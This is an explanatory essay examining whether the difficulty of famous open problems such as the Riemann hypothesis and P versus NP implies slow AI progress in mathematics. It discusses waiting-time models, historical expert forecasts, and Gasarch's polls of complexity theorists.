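# Does the difficulty of open mathematical problems imply slow AI progress in research mathematics?

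## What is the argument from hard open problems to slow AI progress?

An open problem in mathematics is a precise question for which mathematicians have no accepted proof or refutation. Some have stayed open for decades or centuries, and many of the people who knew them best did not expect to live to see them settled. A number of observers therefore concluded that artificial intelligence (AI) would advance slowly in research mathematics, reasoning that if the best mathematicians need a century for a problem, machines will need a long time too. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of these problems, so that reasoning can now be tested against a record.

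### Problems, proofs and checked proofs

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians have proposed as true but not yet proved. A proof is a chain of reasoning from accepted axioms to the statement, and a refutation is a proof that the statement is false. The philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* that open questions never run out, because people keep posing new ones and the language of mathematics can express infinitely many statements.

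The argument about AI usually concerns a small, famous set of open problems. The best-known list is the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In May 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered one million dollars for each, with no time limit. According to Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles in *The Millennium Prize Problems*, the founders wanted to record some of the hardest problems mathematicians were struggling with at the time. Anyone who generalizes from this list to all of mathematics is therefore relying on a sample that experts chose for its difficulty.

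Published proofs leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, and other mathematicians check the proofs by reading them. A machine-checked proof has to include every step. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant with a large library of verified mathematics called Mathlib (Taylor 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). The proof's author writes the statement and the proof as code, and a program checks that each step follows.

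Such a check covers only the proof, not whether the code states the right theorem. Kevin Buzzard, who runs the blog Xena, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's last theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. An obvious way of writing this in Lean compiles but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any purported proof of it, but a person has to notice that the statement is wrong. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe adding a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib while the problem was still open. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) later confirmed that the new proof proves exactly that statement.

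### The Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that only 1 and themselves divide. Primes thin out in a regular way on average: near a large number x, about one number in log x is prime (log being the natural logarithm). In 1859 Bernhard Riemann gave a formula for the number of primes below x. Its main term comes from that average, and its corrections come from the zeros of the zeta function,

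ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

A zero is a value of s, a complex number with a real and an imaginary part, at which the function equals 0. Riemann extended the function to values of s at which the sum has no finite value. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are obvious. He conjectured that all the others have real part 1/2, so that they lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. The closer the zeros are to that line, the more regular the primes, as the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Riemann’s 1859 Manuscript* explains. The average predicts about 78,627 primes below one million, and the actual number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error in the predicted number of primes below x is at most roughly the size of the square root of x, for every x. Bombieri, who wrote the official description for the Clay prize, reported that many mathematicians thought the hypothesis was probably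 the most important open problem in pure mathematics.

Computers had confirmed the first ten trillion zeros by 2004, but this fell well short of a proof. Sarnak (2004), in *Problems of the Millennium*, gave a reason for caution even about its value as evidence. The number of zeros up to a given height deviates from the expected number, and this deviation grows extremely slowly. The largest observed value was about 3.2, and Sarnak suggested that the true behaviour might not show until the deviation reached something like 100, far beyond the range of any computer.

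P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. For example, a computer might have to decide whether some of the numbers 14, 23, 37, 58, 71 and 90 add up to 131. Anyone can check the answer 23 + 37 + 71 with two additions. Finding it by trial means going through up to 64 selections, and with sixty numbers there are more than a billion billion. "Quickly" means that the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can decide within such a bound. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short certificate, like the three numbers above, that an algorithm can check within such a bound.

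P versus NP is unusual among the prize problems because it bears on how hard it is to find proofs. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, so finding a proof of reasonable length is the kind of search that P versus NP concerns. Stephen Cook observed in his chapter for Carlson and colleagues that a practical algorithm showing P = NP would let a computer find a formal proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one, perhaps including all the other prize problems. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ.

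### Four things "difficult" can mean

People who call these problems difficult may mean that they have been open for a long time. The Riemann hypothesis was open for 167 years. A problem's age is easy to measure, but it is a poor proxy for the effort spent on it. In 2026, shortly before the proof, Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* reported that hardly anyone in the field was working on the Riemann hypothesis, and Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that nothing was happening and that he did not expect anything to. Many of the finest mathematicians had tried it earlier, so the total effort was not small, but it was far from 167 years of steady work. P versus NP is more than a century younger, but Cook cited some thirty years of attempts by a vast number of programmers and engineers to find fast algorithms, motivated by industrial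 money.

A problem may also be difficult because the tools for it do not exist yet. Sarnak contrasted the Riemann hypothesis with Fermat's last theorem, which Frey, Serre and Ribet had tied to a mainstream conjecture about modular forms. That link gave specialists somewhere to start, and Sarnak could point to no comparable advance for the Riemann hypothesis. The situation for P versus NP was in one way worse, since Cook could cite a result suggesting that one of the field's standard methods cannot separate P from NP.

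A problem's difficulty can also be measured by the length of its shortest proof. Logicians have studied this much more than the difficulty of finding a proof, as Arana and Stafford (2023) note in *On the difficulty of discovering mathematical proofs*. A short answer can be hard to find. For example, if someone multiplies two 100-digit primes, the primes take four lines to write down but may take years to recover from the product. Conversely, Dean and Naibo remark that formalizing an informal proof can be long and arduous while needing little more than care. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines, but that is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof.

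Of these four, only the length of the shortest proof is fixed by the statement and the axioms. How long a problem has been open, how much effort has been spent on it and which tools are missing all depend on what people have done so far.

### A constant chance per year

The simplest model of waiting supposes that a problem still open at the start of a year has the same small chance, λ, of a solution during that year, whichever year it is. The chance that it survives T years is then (1 − λ) multiplied by itself T times, which for small λ is very nearly e^(−λT). So

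P(solved within T years) = 1 − e^(−λT)

Strictly, λ is a rate, and the chance of a solution in a given year is 1 − e^(−λ), but at λ = 0.01 the two differ by only about 0.00005. The mean wait is 1/λ. The median, the time by which half of such problems are solved, is ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ. It is shorter than the mean because a few very long waits pull the mean up.

*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) fitted a λ of 0.01 per year to past conjectures. At that rate, the mean wait for a solution is 100 years and the median is 69. The chance of a solution is about 10% within ten years, 39% within fifty and 63% within a hundred.

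The model is memoryless. If λ is 0.01, the mean remaining wait is 100 years, whether the problem was posed today or 150 years ago. In practice nobody knows λ for a given problem, and a long wait is some evidence that it is low. The value of λ depends on both the problem's difficulty and the research effort, meaning the amount of competent work that goes into it each year. If the chance of success rises in proportion to effort, twenty times the effort raises λ from 0.01 to 0.2 and cuts the median wait from 69 years to three and a half. If the solution needs an idea that more work of the same sort does not produce, λ may hardly change.

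### Three versions of the argument

The first version reasons from waiting times.

- 1.1 Famous conjectures have usually waited many decades for a proof or refutation.
- 1.2 Those still open will go on being solved at about the same rate.
- Conclusion: AI will settle few of them for decades, and so will advance slowly in research mathematics.

Bergal makes a related argument in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page from the forecasting group AI Impacts. Bergal suggests that how long mathematical conjectures have taken to resolve may give a starting estimate for open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that those resemble problems in mathematics. That argument is about how long people take to solve problems in AI, whereas the version above is about how long AI will take to solve problems in mathematics.

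The second version is based on lifetime statements, in which experts predict whether a problem will be solved in their lifetime.

- 2.1 Leading experts do not expect a solution in their lifetime.
- 2.2 Experts' expectations of this kind are a reliable guide to how long a problem will take.
- Conclusion: as before.

The third version of the argument, which doesn't rely on history or opinion, goes back to the 1970s, when James Lighthill and Michael Rabin warned that the number of possibilities a theorem-proving program must search explodes as problems grow. Dean and Naibo updated it, and their premises are, in outline:

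- 3.1 Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the theory of computation accurately measures how difficult it is, by classifying the general problem "does this statement follow from these axioms?"
- 3.2 For the axioms mathematicians actually use, that general problem ranks very high in difficulty.
- 3.3 If a problem ranks that high, no computer we can build will be able to decide arbitrary cases of it in practice.
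- Conclusion: AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs.

*Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, a shorter restatement in the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, softens 3.1 so that the theory only approximates the difficulty. The change is sensible, but it means the theorems support the conclusion less directly.

### The premise that the first two versions share

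Premises 1.1 to 2.2 do not mention machines, and yet the conclusion is about machines. The historical value of λ reflects a certain number of mathematicians, working human hours within human careers. An expert who says "not in my lifetime" is usually judging the prospects of colleagues. To get from there to AI, both versions need a bridge:

- B. What is slow for mathematicians will be slow for AI, on a similar calendar.

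B makes two independent claims. The first is that the problems that are hardest for people are also hardest for machines. The second is about how long machines will take to solve them. It could be false even if the first is true, because machines might solve the same problems in the same order as people but in a tenth of the time.

The calendar comparison appears in careful writing. In July 2025, after an AI system had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not clearly on the horizon (reproduced in Willison 2025). He compared the hour and a half that contestants spend on each problem with the months or years that good research takes. That comparison alone is B, but Litt also listed obstacles for the AI systems themselves, including long-term planning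 and a lack of training data, and allowed that some or all of them might soon disappear. His case for caution is therefore much stronger than the time comparison alone.

Some experts build B into the forecast itself. In *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that he did not expect people, machines, or both together to resolve P versus NP in his lifetime. An argument from such a forecast doesn't need B as a separate step, but premise 2.2 becomes more demanding, because the expert must be a good judge of future AI as well as of the problem.

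The version from theorems does not need B either, because its premises apply to any computer. However, it does not predict a date, because "inherently difficult" does not specify a value for λ. It also concerns arbitrary statements, and Dean and Naibo concede that the questions mathematicians choose to work on may be easier or harder than is typical. They wrote that automated techniques resolving a longstanding open question would cast doubt on the argument's relevance, but in 2024 they knew of no high-profile case.

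The "and so" in the first conclusion also assumes that the famous problems are a fair gauge of the rest of research mathematics (call this premise G). Without G, slow progress on famous problems would not imply slow progress in the field as a whole. Different evidence bears on each premise.

| Premise | Where the evidence comes |
|---|---|
| 1.1 and 1.2: famous conjectures wait for decades, and the past rate will continue | How long have famous conjectures taken, and does that predict the rest? |
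| 2.1: experts do not expect a solution in their lifetime | What does a mathematician mean by "not in my lifetime"?; What did polls of experts on P versus NP find? |
| 2.2: such expectations are reliable | How well did forecasts of machine mathematics do? |
| 3.1 to 3.3: theorems make proof discovery hard for any machine | Do theorems about computation show that finding proofs stays hard for machines? |
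| B: slow for mathematicians means slow for AI | What happened when AI systems were set on famous problems?; Is a problem that is hard for people also hard for AI? |
| G: famous problems are a fair gauge of research mathematics | Is solving a famous problem the same as making a deep discovery? |

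## What does a mathematician mean by "not in my lifetime"?

Experts usually say "not in my lifetime" in passing, in a lecture or a conversation, without giving a date or a probability. Anyone who wants to use such a remark as evidence has to work out what the speaker was claiming, and then check how similar remarks turned out in the past.

### Hilbert's three forecasts

The best-known example comes from David Hilbert, the German mathematician who presented a list of 23 open problems in 1900. In a lecture at Göttingen around 1920, he named three problems in number theory that look simple but are extremely hard: the Riemann hypothesis, Fermat's last theorem and the transcendence of 2^√2. A number is transcendental if it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. For example, √2 is not transcendental, because it solves x² − 2 = 0.

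Hilbert told his audience that there had been much recent progress on the Riemann hypothesis and that he was very hopeful of living to see a proof. He said that Fermat's last theorem seemed to need entirely new methods, and that perhaps the youngest people present would live to see it solved. He said that nobody in the hall would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental.

The proofs came in the reverse of the order Hilbert had predicted. Rodion Kuzmin published the proof for 2^√2 in 1930, Andrew Wiles published his of Fermat's last theorem in 1995, and the Riemann hypothesis stayed open until 2026. Hilbert died in 1943, so he lived to see only the proof for 2^√2, which he had said nobody would live to see.

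The story is second-hand. Cosgrave, in *Hilbert's seventh problem. Gelfond, Schneider*, quotes it from Constance Reid's 1970 biography of Hilbert. Reid was reporting what Carl Ludwig Siegel, who had come to Göttingen as a student in 1919, remembered of the lecture. The story is more credible because, according to Reid, Siegel reminded Hilbert of the remark in a letter about ten years later, when the proof for 2^√2 was new, so he was not recalling it for the first time in old age. The wording has also changed in retelling. Reid's version is about lifetimes, but Karatarakis and Wiedijk (2026), in *A formalization of the Gelfond-Schneider theorem*, write without giving a source that Hilbert thought the problem would probably not be solved before the other two.

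Hilbert was badly wrong about 2^√2. He had written in 1900 that problems of this sort must lead to entirely new methods, but an important part of the method was already in print when he gave his later lecture. In 1916 George Pólya proved a theorem about functions that are differentiable everywhere in the complex plane. If such a function takes whole-number values at 0, 1, 2, 3, ... and grows more slowly than 2^z, it must be a polynomial. The proof writes the function as a series fitted to its values at those points. Slow growth makes the later coefficients, suitably scaled, smaller than 1 in absolute value, and since the scaled coefficients are whole numbers, they must be 0.

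In 1929 Alexander Gelfond used the same device on e^π. If e^π were algebraic, the function e^(πz) would take algebraic values at every point a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. Gelfond fitted a series to the function at those points. The function's limited growth makes the nth coefficient at most about e^(−n log n), while the arithmetic of algebraic numbers makes any non-zero coefficient at least about e^(−½ n log n). For large n the bounds contradict each other, so the coefficient must be 0. The function would then be a polynomial, which it is not, so e^π is transcendental. Siegel and Kuzmin each extended the method to 2^√2 soon afterwards, and in 1934 Gelfond and Theodor Schneider independently settled the general case.

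Hilbert knew how far existing methods had got on each problem, but he could not see that a theorem about whole-number values of functions, seemingly a different subject, contained the technique needed to prove that 2^√2 is transcendental. He made the opposite mistake with the Riemann hypothesis, where he was too optimistic because he took recent progress as a sign that the rest would follow.

### Washington on Fermat and Riemann

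Larry Washington, a number theorist at the University of Maryland, made a more accurate prediction about Fermat's last theorem. After a 1989 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* showed a starship captain in the far future still working on the problem, William Gasarch, a complexity theorist at the same university, asked Washington when he thought it would be solved. "It will be solved within the next 10 years," Washington said, as Gasarch recalls in Computational Complexity's *Problem X won't be solved in MY lifetime* (2022). Wiles announced a proof in 1993, repaired a flaw in it with Richard Taylor in 1994, and published it in 1995.

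By 1989 specialists had already linked the problem to modular forms, so Washington was judging a problem with a known route to a solution. When Gasarch asked about the Riemann hypothesis, which had no such route, Washington answered, "In your lifetime but not in mine."

Gasarch is about ten years the younger, thought both of them were in good health, and doubted that anyone could be so precise. The constant-rate model bears him out. Suppose that Washington had 20 years left and Gasarch 30. The forecast comes true only if the proof arrives between years 20 and 30, and the chance of that is

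e^(−20λ) − e^(−30λ)

This peaks at about 15%, when λ is about 4% a year. Taken literally, Washington's answer was very unlikely to be right whatever the true value of λ, but he may have meant only "some decades from now".

*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) recounts that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI system Claude, announced a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026. That was less than five years after Gasarch's post, and much sooner than the remark suggests.

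In the comments under the post, a reader asked why the Riemann hypothesis might be solved within a lifetime and P versus NP might not. Gasarch replied that he thought there had been some progress on the Riemann hypothesis around the time Washington spoke, though it seemed to have died down since, and that he had seen none on P versus NP. Hilbert had also judged by recent progress a century earlier. This method failed for the Riemann hypothesis both times, since the burst of progress Hilbert saw did not lead to a proof, and the proof came when specialists saw nothing happening.

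Gasarch also lists things he has said in class. He did not think P versus NP would be solved in his lifetime. He said he could imagine a proof in his lifetime that P = BPP (roughly, that fast algorithms gain nothing essential from random choices), but he had said that ten years earlier and was "less imaginative now". He hoped to see a solution of the muffin problem, a puzzle about sharing muffins without cutting very small pieces, and he did. Only the remark about P versus NP indicates how likely he thought a result was, because someone can imagine an event, or hope for it, while giving it a 5% chance.

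### From a lifetime to a probability

The other weakness in such statements is that the period they cover depends on the speaker's age. A nine-year-old, Ilya Hajiaghayi, asked "What about in my lifetime?" after Gasarch said in a recorded lecture that he did not expect quantum computers to threaten cryptography in his own.

Under the constant-rate formula, P = 1 − e^(−λT), two people who agree on λ can disagree about whether a problem will be solved in their lifetimes, because they have different numbers of years left (T). Suppose that an expert with 25 years left says "not in my lifetime" and means only that the chance is below 50%. Then λ must be below ln 2/25, or about 2.8% a year. If λ is just under that limit, a student with 65 years left should put the chance of living to see the solution at about 84%.

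| λ, per year | Chance of a solution with 25 years left | Chance with 65 years left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% | 28% |
| 1% | 22% | 48% |
| 2% | 39% | 73% |
| 2.8% | 50% | 84% |
| 4% | 63% | 93% |

For any λ between about 1.1% and 2.8%, the student and the expert give opposite answers. At 1%, the rate Hisano and Sornette fitted to past conjectures, both say no, though the student only narrowly. So nearly any adult who knows that rate but nothing about the problem should say "not in my lifetime" about a typical famous conjecture, and a 60-year-old expert who says it tells us very little. It would be more informative if a 25-year-old said it, or if the expert gave a probability. For example, if the expert with 25 years left means a 10% chance, λ is about 0.4% and the student's chance drops to 24%.

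The expert doesn't know how long they will live, but this uncertainty changes the chance very little. If they are equally likely to live 15 or 35 more years, the chance at λ = 2.8% is 48% instead of 50%.

We can convert Hilbert's forecasts in the same way, provided that Reid has his meaning right. If the youngest listeners had 60 years left, his remark about 2^√2 implies that λ was below 1.2% and that the chance of a proof within ten years was at most 11%. If "very hopeful" meant better than even odds over his own next 20 years, λ for the Riemann hypothesis was above 3.5%, and the chance that it would stay open for another 106 years was under 3%. Either surprise alone could be bad luck, but if the two problems were independent, the chance of both was at most about 0.3%.

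The conversion also assumes that λ stays the same for the rest of the speaker's life, but AI could change it substantially. Fortnow's forecast about P versus NP explicitly covered machines as well as people, but most lifetime statements don't specify who will be doing the work. Suppose an expert with 25 years left puts λ at 0.5% a year for human effort alone, which gives a 12% chance of a solution in that time. If there is also a one-in-five chance that machines raise λ to 10% a year after five years, the overall chance rises to about 27%. An expert who thought hard about the problem but didn't consider machines could therefore be right about λ for human effort and still give less than half the correct overall chance.

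A respondent to one of Gasarch's polls wrote that people have some sense of the next ten years, perhaps twenty, and that anything beyond is guesswork. Gasarch turned this into a general rule that confidence in a prediction for x years from now should be below 1/ln(x). The limit is about 43% for ten years ahead, 31% for 25 and 22% for a hundred. A reader objected that the rule breaks down for small x. Between one year and e years (about 2.7), the limit is above 100%, so it has no effect. Below one year the logarithm is negative, so the rule makes no sense.

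The rule also fails for large x, at least for yes-or-no questions. Beyond about 7.4 years, the limit is below 50%, so "solved by then" and "not solved by then" would both have to be less likely than not, even though one of them must be true. Gasarch's own view that P versus NP won't be solved in his lifetime breaks the rule if he lives longer than that. The rule is reasonable as a caution about detailed predictions, which is probably all he intended.

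### Do people date events by their own deaths?

The speaker's age might affect not only the answer but also the belief behind it. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired, proposed this in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog The Technium. He named the idea after Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers, and that they expected the technology to arrive just before they were due to die. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions of this kind and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn 70. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case. Maes never wrote up the talk and did not keep the data.

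Kelly's general law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's own lifetime. This is weaker than what Maes reported, because an event can fall within a lifetime without falling near its end. Kelly's own evidence is weaker than his law, since about half of the predictions he gathered of the Singularity, the arrival of superhuman machine intelligence, fell within the predictor's lifetime, even assuming everyone lives to 100.

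Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the stronger claim. Of the 257 AI predictions in their database, 95 gave a time for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each of these to a single date. For 55 predictions, they could estimate how long the predictor would live, so they compared the predicted date of AI with the expected date of death. If the claim were true, the two dates would tend to be close. They were within five years of each other for only 12 of the 55 predictions (22%). Armstrong's earlier write-up, *AI timeline predictions*, had found 6 out of 37 (16%). If the predicted dates were spread evenly over the thirty years before and after each expected death, about 17% would fall within five years of it by chance.

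Armstrong and Sotala did find a cluster of predictions, with 34 of the 95 placing AI 16 to 25 years ahead. This can look like the Maes-Garreau effect in people of about 60, for whom "twenty years away" happens to be near the end of life. Comparing the young with the old is a better test. If people dated AI by their own deaths, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of around fifty years and a 70-year-old around ten, so age and predicted wait would be strongly negatively correlated. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 in an edited version of the same dataset, which is practically zero.

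The paper also reported that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, but that result rested on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the column taken to mark experts recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The error doesn't affect the comparison of dates with lifespans, which doesn't use that column.

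AI Impacts suggests that the effect might still exist for technologies that could save the predictor's life, such as mind uploading. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not save anyone's life, so there is little reason to expect mathematicians to predict that one will come just before the end of their lifetimes. If anything, Washington's answer put a proof slightly later than that.

Armstrong and Sotala draw on research which found that experts judge well on repeated tasks with quick feedback. Predictions about century-old problems have neither feature, since a mathematician may see only a handful of famous conjectures settled in a career. Armstrong and Sotala also separate "grind", which is progress through a lot of foreseeable work, from "insight", which depends on ideas nobody has had yet. People can forecast grind fairly well, but insight is so hard to predict that, they wrote, mathematicians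 seldom try to say when major problems will be solved. They used the Riemann hypothesis as an example. Because of its age, they thought it was probably not about to be solved, but they wanted much wider error bars on any such estimate. Fermat's last theorem in 1989 was perhaps closer to grind than the Riemann hypothesis ever was, which may be why Washington's first forecast was the better one.

### Which forecasts people retell

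A handful of remarks by two mathematicians is a tiny, non-random sample. Derbyshire (2003), in *Prime Obsession*, mentions a "vast number of anecdotes" about Hilbert and tells three, one of which he calls apocryphal but quite possibly true. In another, taken from Reid, Hilbert speaks at the funeral of a student who had written a flawed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and soon starts lecturing the mourners on functions of a complex variable. People repeat these stories because they are funny. The 1920 lecture has lasted for a similar reason, because events reversed the order in which Hilbert expected the three problems to be solved. If he had been right, Siegel would have had less reason to remember the lecture and Reid less reason to print it.

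Selection favours early dates in public predictions about technology. A contributor to the forum LessWrong argues in *disappointment in the future* that publishers pick the most exciting predictions, which come from people who expect fast change. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the database Armstrong and Sotala used is skewed the same way, because people who thought AI was close were more likely to say so in public.

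The remembered record of "not in my lifetime" forecasts is biased toward failures, because the speaker can live to see the forecast fail but not to see it come true. Suppose a hundred experts, each with 25 years left, say it about a hundred different problems, each with a 1% chance of being solved in any given year (λ = 1%). About 22 of them will be wrong, and people will retell those cases. The other 78 will die with their problems still open, and hardly anyone will mention what they said. We should therefore expect a collection of embarrassing quotations even if experts judge these chances perfectly, and we can't infer from Hilbert's failed forecasts how often such forecasts fail. Measuring that requires asking many experts the same question and recording all their answers before the outcome is known, as Gasarch did in his polls on P versus NP.

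## What did polls of experts on P versus NP find?

William Gasarch has polled theoretical computer scientists three times on whether P equals NP and when somebody will settle the question. He published the results in 2002, 2012 and 2019 in SIGACT News, a newsletter for the field. The problem was still open on 3 December 2026, when Lance Fortnow wrote about it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Some of the dates that respondents predicted have already passed without a solution.

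### How Gasarch asked

For the first poll, described in *The P=?NP Poll* (Gasarch, 2002), Gasarch posted to newsgroups and emailed theorists whose addresses he had, and exactly 100 people answered. For the second, described in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74* (Gasarch, 2012), he emailed out questions and posted them on his blog, and received 152 answers. Both times people could reply in their own words. The 2012 question about dates was "When do you think it will be resolved?" Gasarch avoided survey software because he wanted people to be free to say, for example, that they hoped nobody would ever resolve the problem.

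Gasarch ran the third poll online through SurveyMonkey, with boxes to tick, and 124 people answered (Gasarch 2019, *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*). He suspected that many felt obliged to tick a box even though they could leave a question blank. He was probably right, judging by the answers on whether P = BPP, the question about random choices. In 2012 only 13 people volunteered an opinion, and all of them said yes. In 2019, 94 people answered and 33 said no, although nearly everyone Gasarch considered an expert still said yes.

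The same thing seems to have happened with the question about dates. In 2002, 21 people gave no answer, in 2012 eight said they didn't know, and in 2019 the number was zero.

None of the three groups was a random sample, because people chose whether to answer, and those who knew Gasarch or read his blog were more likely to see the questions. Only 28 people answered both of the first two polls, so a change in the results may reflect who replied rather than a change of mind. In the 2019 poll, 61 of the 94 people who gave their highest degree had a doctorate. A few respondents were plainly joking. Gasarch (2019), in *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now!*, mentions five who expected the solution to come from Harambe, a dead gorilla who became an internet joke.

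### The dates

In the first poll, 62% of respondents expected a resolution before 2100, compared with 53% in the second and 66% in the third. The table shows how many people named each period.

| Period named | 2002 | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2009 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010–2019 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 2020–2029 | 13 | 17 | 26 |
| 2030–2039 | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| 2040–2049 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| 2050–2059 | 12 | 10 | 9 |
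| 2060–2069 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| 2070–2079 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| 2080–2099 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2100–2199 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| 2200 or later | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| "A long time" | 0 | 22 | 7 |
| Never | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| No answer or don't know | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Sum of the column | 100 | 130 | 132 |
| Actual respondents | 100 | 152 | 124 |

The last two columns don't add up to the number of respondents. The 2012 column is 22 short, but the totals Gasarch printed for that year (81 people before 2100, 63 later or never, 8 who didn't know) do add up to 152. Comparing them with the column shows that 21 of the 22 missing answers belong after 2100. The 2019 column has eight answers too many, but its totals of 84 before 2100 and 40 after add up to 124. The totals are therefore more reliable than the counts by decade, though 84 out of 124 is 68%, not the printed 66%.

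A more important error in the 2012 article makes the rise in pessimism among experts look much larger than it was. Gasarch wrote that the share expecting a resolution after 2100 had risen from 17% to 63%, but 63 was the number of people, and the share was 41%.

Which year was most optimistic also depends on whether people without an opinion are counted. In Gasarch's percentages, which include them, it was 2019. Among people who gave an answer, the share expecting a resolution before 2100 was highest in 2002, at 78% (62 of 79), compared with 56% in 2012 (81 of 144) and 68% in 2019 (84 of 124).

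These shares are not probabilities. If every respondent thought a proof before 2100 was slightly more likely than not, and named the year by which they gave it an even chance, 100% of them would name a year before 2100. The median answer is easier to interpret. It was in the late 2030s in the 2002 poll, around 2080 in the 2012 poll and in the 2050s in the 2019 poll, or roughly 35, 70 and 35 to 40 years ahead. In the constant-rate model, those waits imply that the annual chance of a solution is about 2%, 1% and 2%, respectively.

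Even the middle answers are rough, because people favor round years. In the 2002 poll, twelve people named a year in the 2050s, compared with five in the 2040s and four in the 2060s. Nobody named a year in the 2090s, but seven named one from 2100 to 2110, and at least six of those chose 2100 itself. Gasarch's figure of 62% counts only answers before 2100, and including 2100 would have raised it to at least 68%.

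### Why did optimism rise after 2012?

The rise between 2012 and 2019 amazed Gasarch, who had seen "little (no?) progress" on the problem in between. One explanation is that fewer specialists answered in 2019. That year, 55% of "the experts", those he judged to have thought seriously about the problem, expected a resolution before 2100, against 69% of the others. The expert figure is almost the same as the 56% of all respondents with an opinion who expected this in 2012.

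Gasarch doesn't give the number of experts, but his percentages imply that there were only around ten. He reports that 99% of the experts, 87% of the others and 88% of all respondents believed P ≠ NP, which is possible only if about one respondent in twelve was an expert. (One person in a group of ten is 10%, so the 99% can't be exact.) If one or two experts had answered differently, the gap between 55% and 69% could have vanished. A change in who answered may well explain the rise, but the poll is too small to show it.

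### Which forecasts have failed?

In Gasarch's 2002 poll, people were asked when P versus NP would be resolved. Of the 79 who answered, 17 named a year before 2020, and all 17 were wrong. Eight of the replies that Gasarch printed named 2020 or 2025, and those were wrong too. One of the eight came from the mathematician Béla Bollobás, who thought somebody would prove P = NP within twenty years. He and a colleague had once believed they had a proof themselves, until they found a fatal mistake in it.

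The 2012 table shows two forecasts for the years before 2020, but the printed replies contain at least four, some of them jokes. Gasarch may have left a few out.

The seventeen failed forecasts all depend on when one problem is solved, so they are weaker evidence against the forecasters than seventeen independent failures would be. If a proof had appeared in 2012, everyone who named the 2010s would have been right and everyone who named 2100 would have been wrong. A poll about one problem therefore can't show how well experts judge open problems in general. The failure of the early forecasts also doesn't show that the late ones are right, since a proof in 2027 would make a forecast of 2100 wrong by 73 years.

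It is more informative to follow one person's predictions over time. As a graduate student in the mid-1970s, Michael Sipser, later a leading complexity theorist, bet an ounce of gold that the problem would be solved by the end of the century, and he paid when it wasn't. In 2002 he predicted that it would take about another 25 years, and in 2012 he asked Gasarch to reuse that answer with the 25 years starting again, which meant about 2037. Jim Owings of the University of Maryland had also expected, in 1975, a solution by 2000, but by 2002 he guessed that it would take more than fifty years, and perhaps forever. Gasarch himself moved from 2100 in the first poll to 200–400 years in the second. In the third he chose 2525, a year he took from a pop song, as he explains in *My Answers to My P vs NP Poll* (2019).

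Stephen Fenner of the University of South Carolina thought in 2002 that nobody would ever resolve the problem, and he offered bets that make his view easier to score: $5,000 that it would stay open for five years, $1,000 for ten, $500 for twenty and $200 for forty. He would have won the first three. The shrinking stakes also show how quickly his confidence fell over longer periods, which we couldn't have learned from the answer "never" alone.

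### How people arrived at a date

The most common complaint in the replies is that nobody knows how to begin. Fortnow wrote in 2002 that no existing technique came close, so the solution might take 5 years or 500. Andy Klapper of the University of Kentucky complained that there was no programme of attack, meaning a list of steps that would settle the question if people could carry them all out. Wiles had such a programme for Fermat's last theorem, and Klapper thought the Riemann hypothesis had one too. Alexander Razborov, who had proved some of the field's main results on why known methods fail, said that researchers lacked even a basic understanding of why the problem was difficult. He added that other great problems had been solved through gradual progress over centuries, and that perhaps this one wasn't old enough.

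These are good reasons to be very unsure of a date, but no date follows from them. Fortnow called any guess meaningless but guessed 2050. Klapper and Razborov gave no year. Jeff Ullman of Stanford thought the field lacked even names for the techniques it would need, and he guessed 100 years by analogy with other famous problems. People who agreed about the state of research made guesses half a century apart or gave no date.

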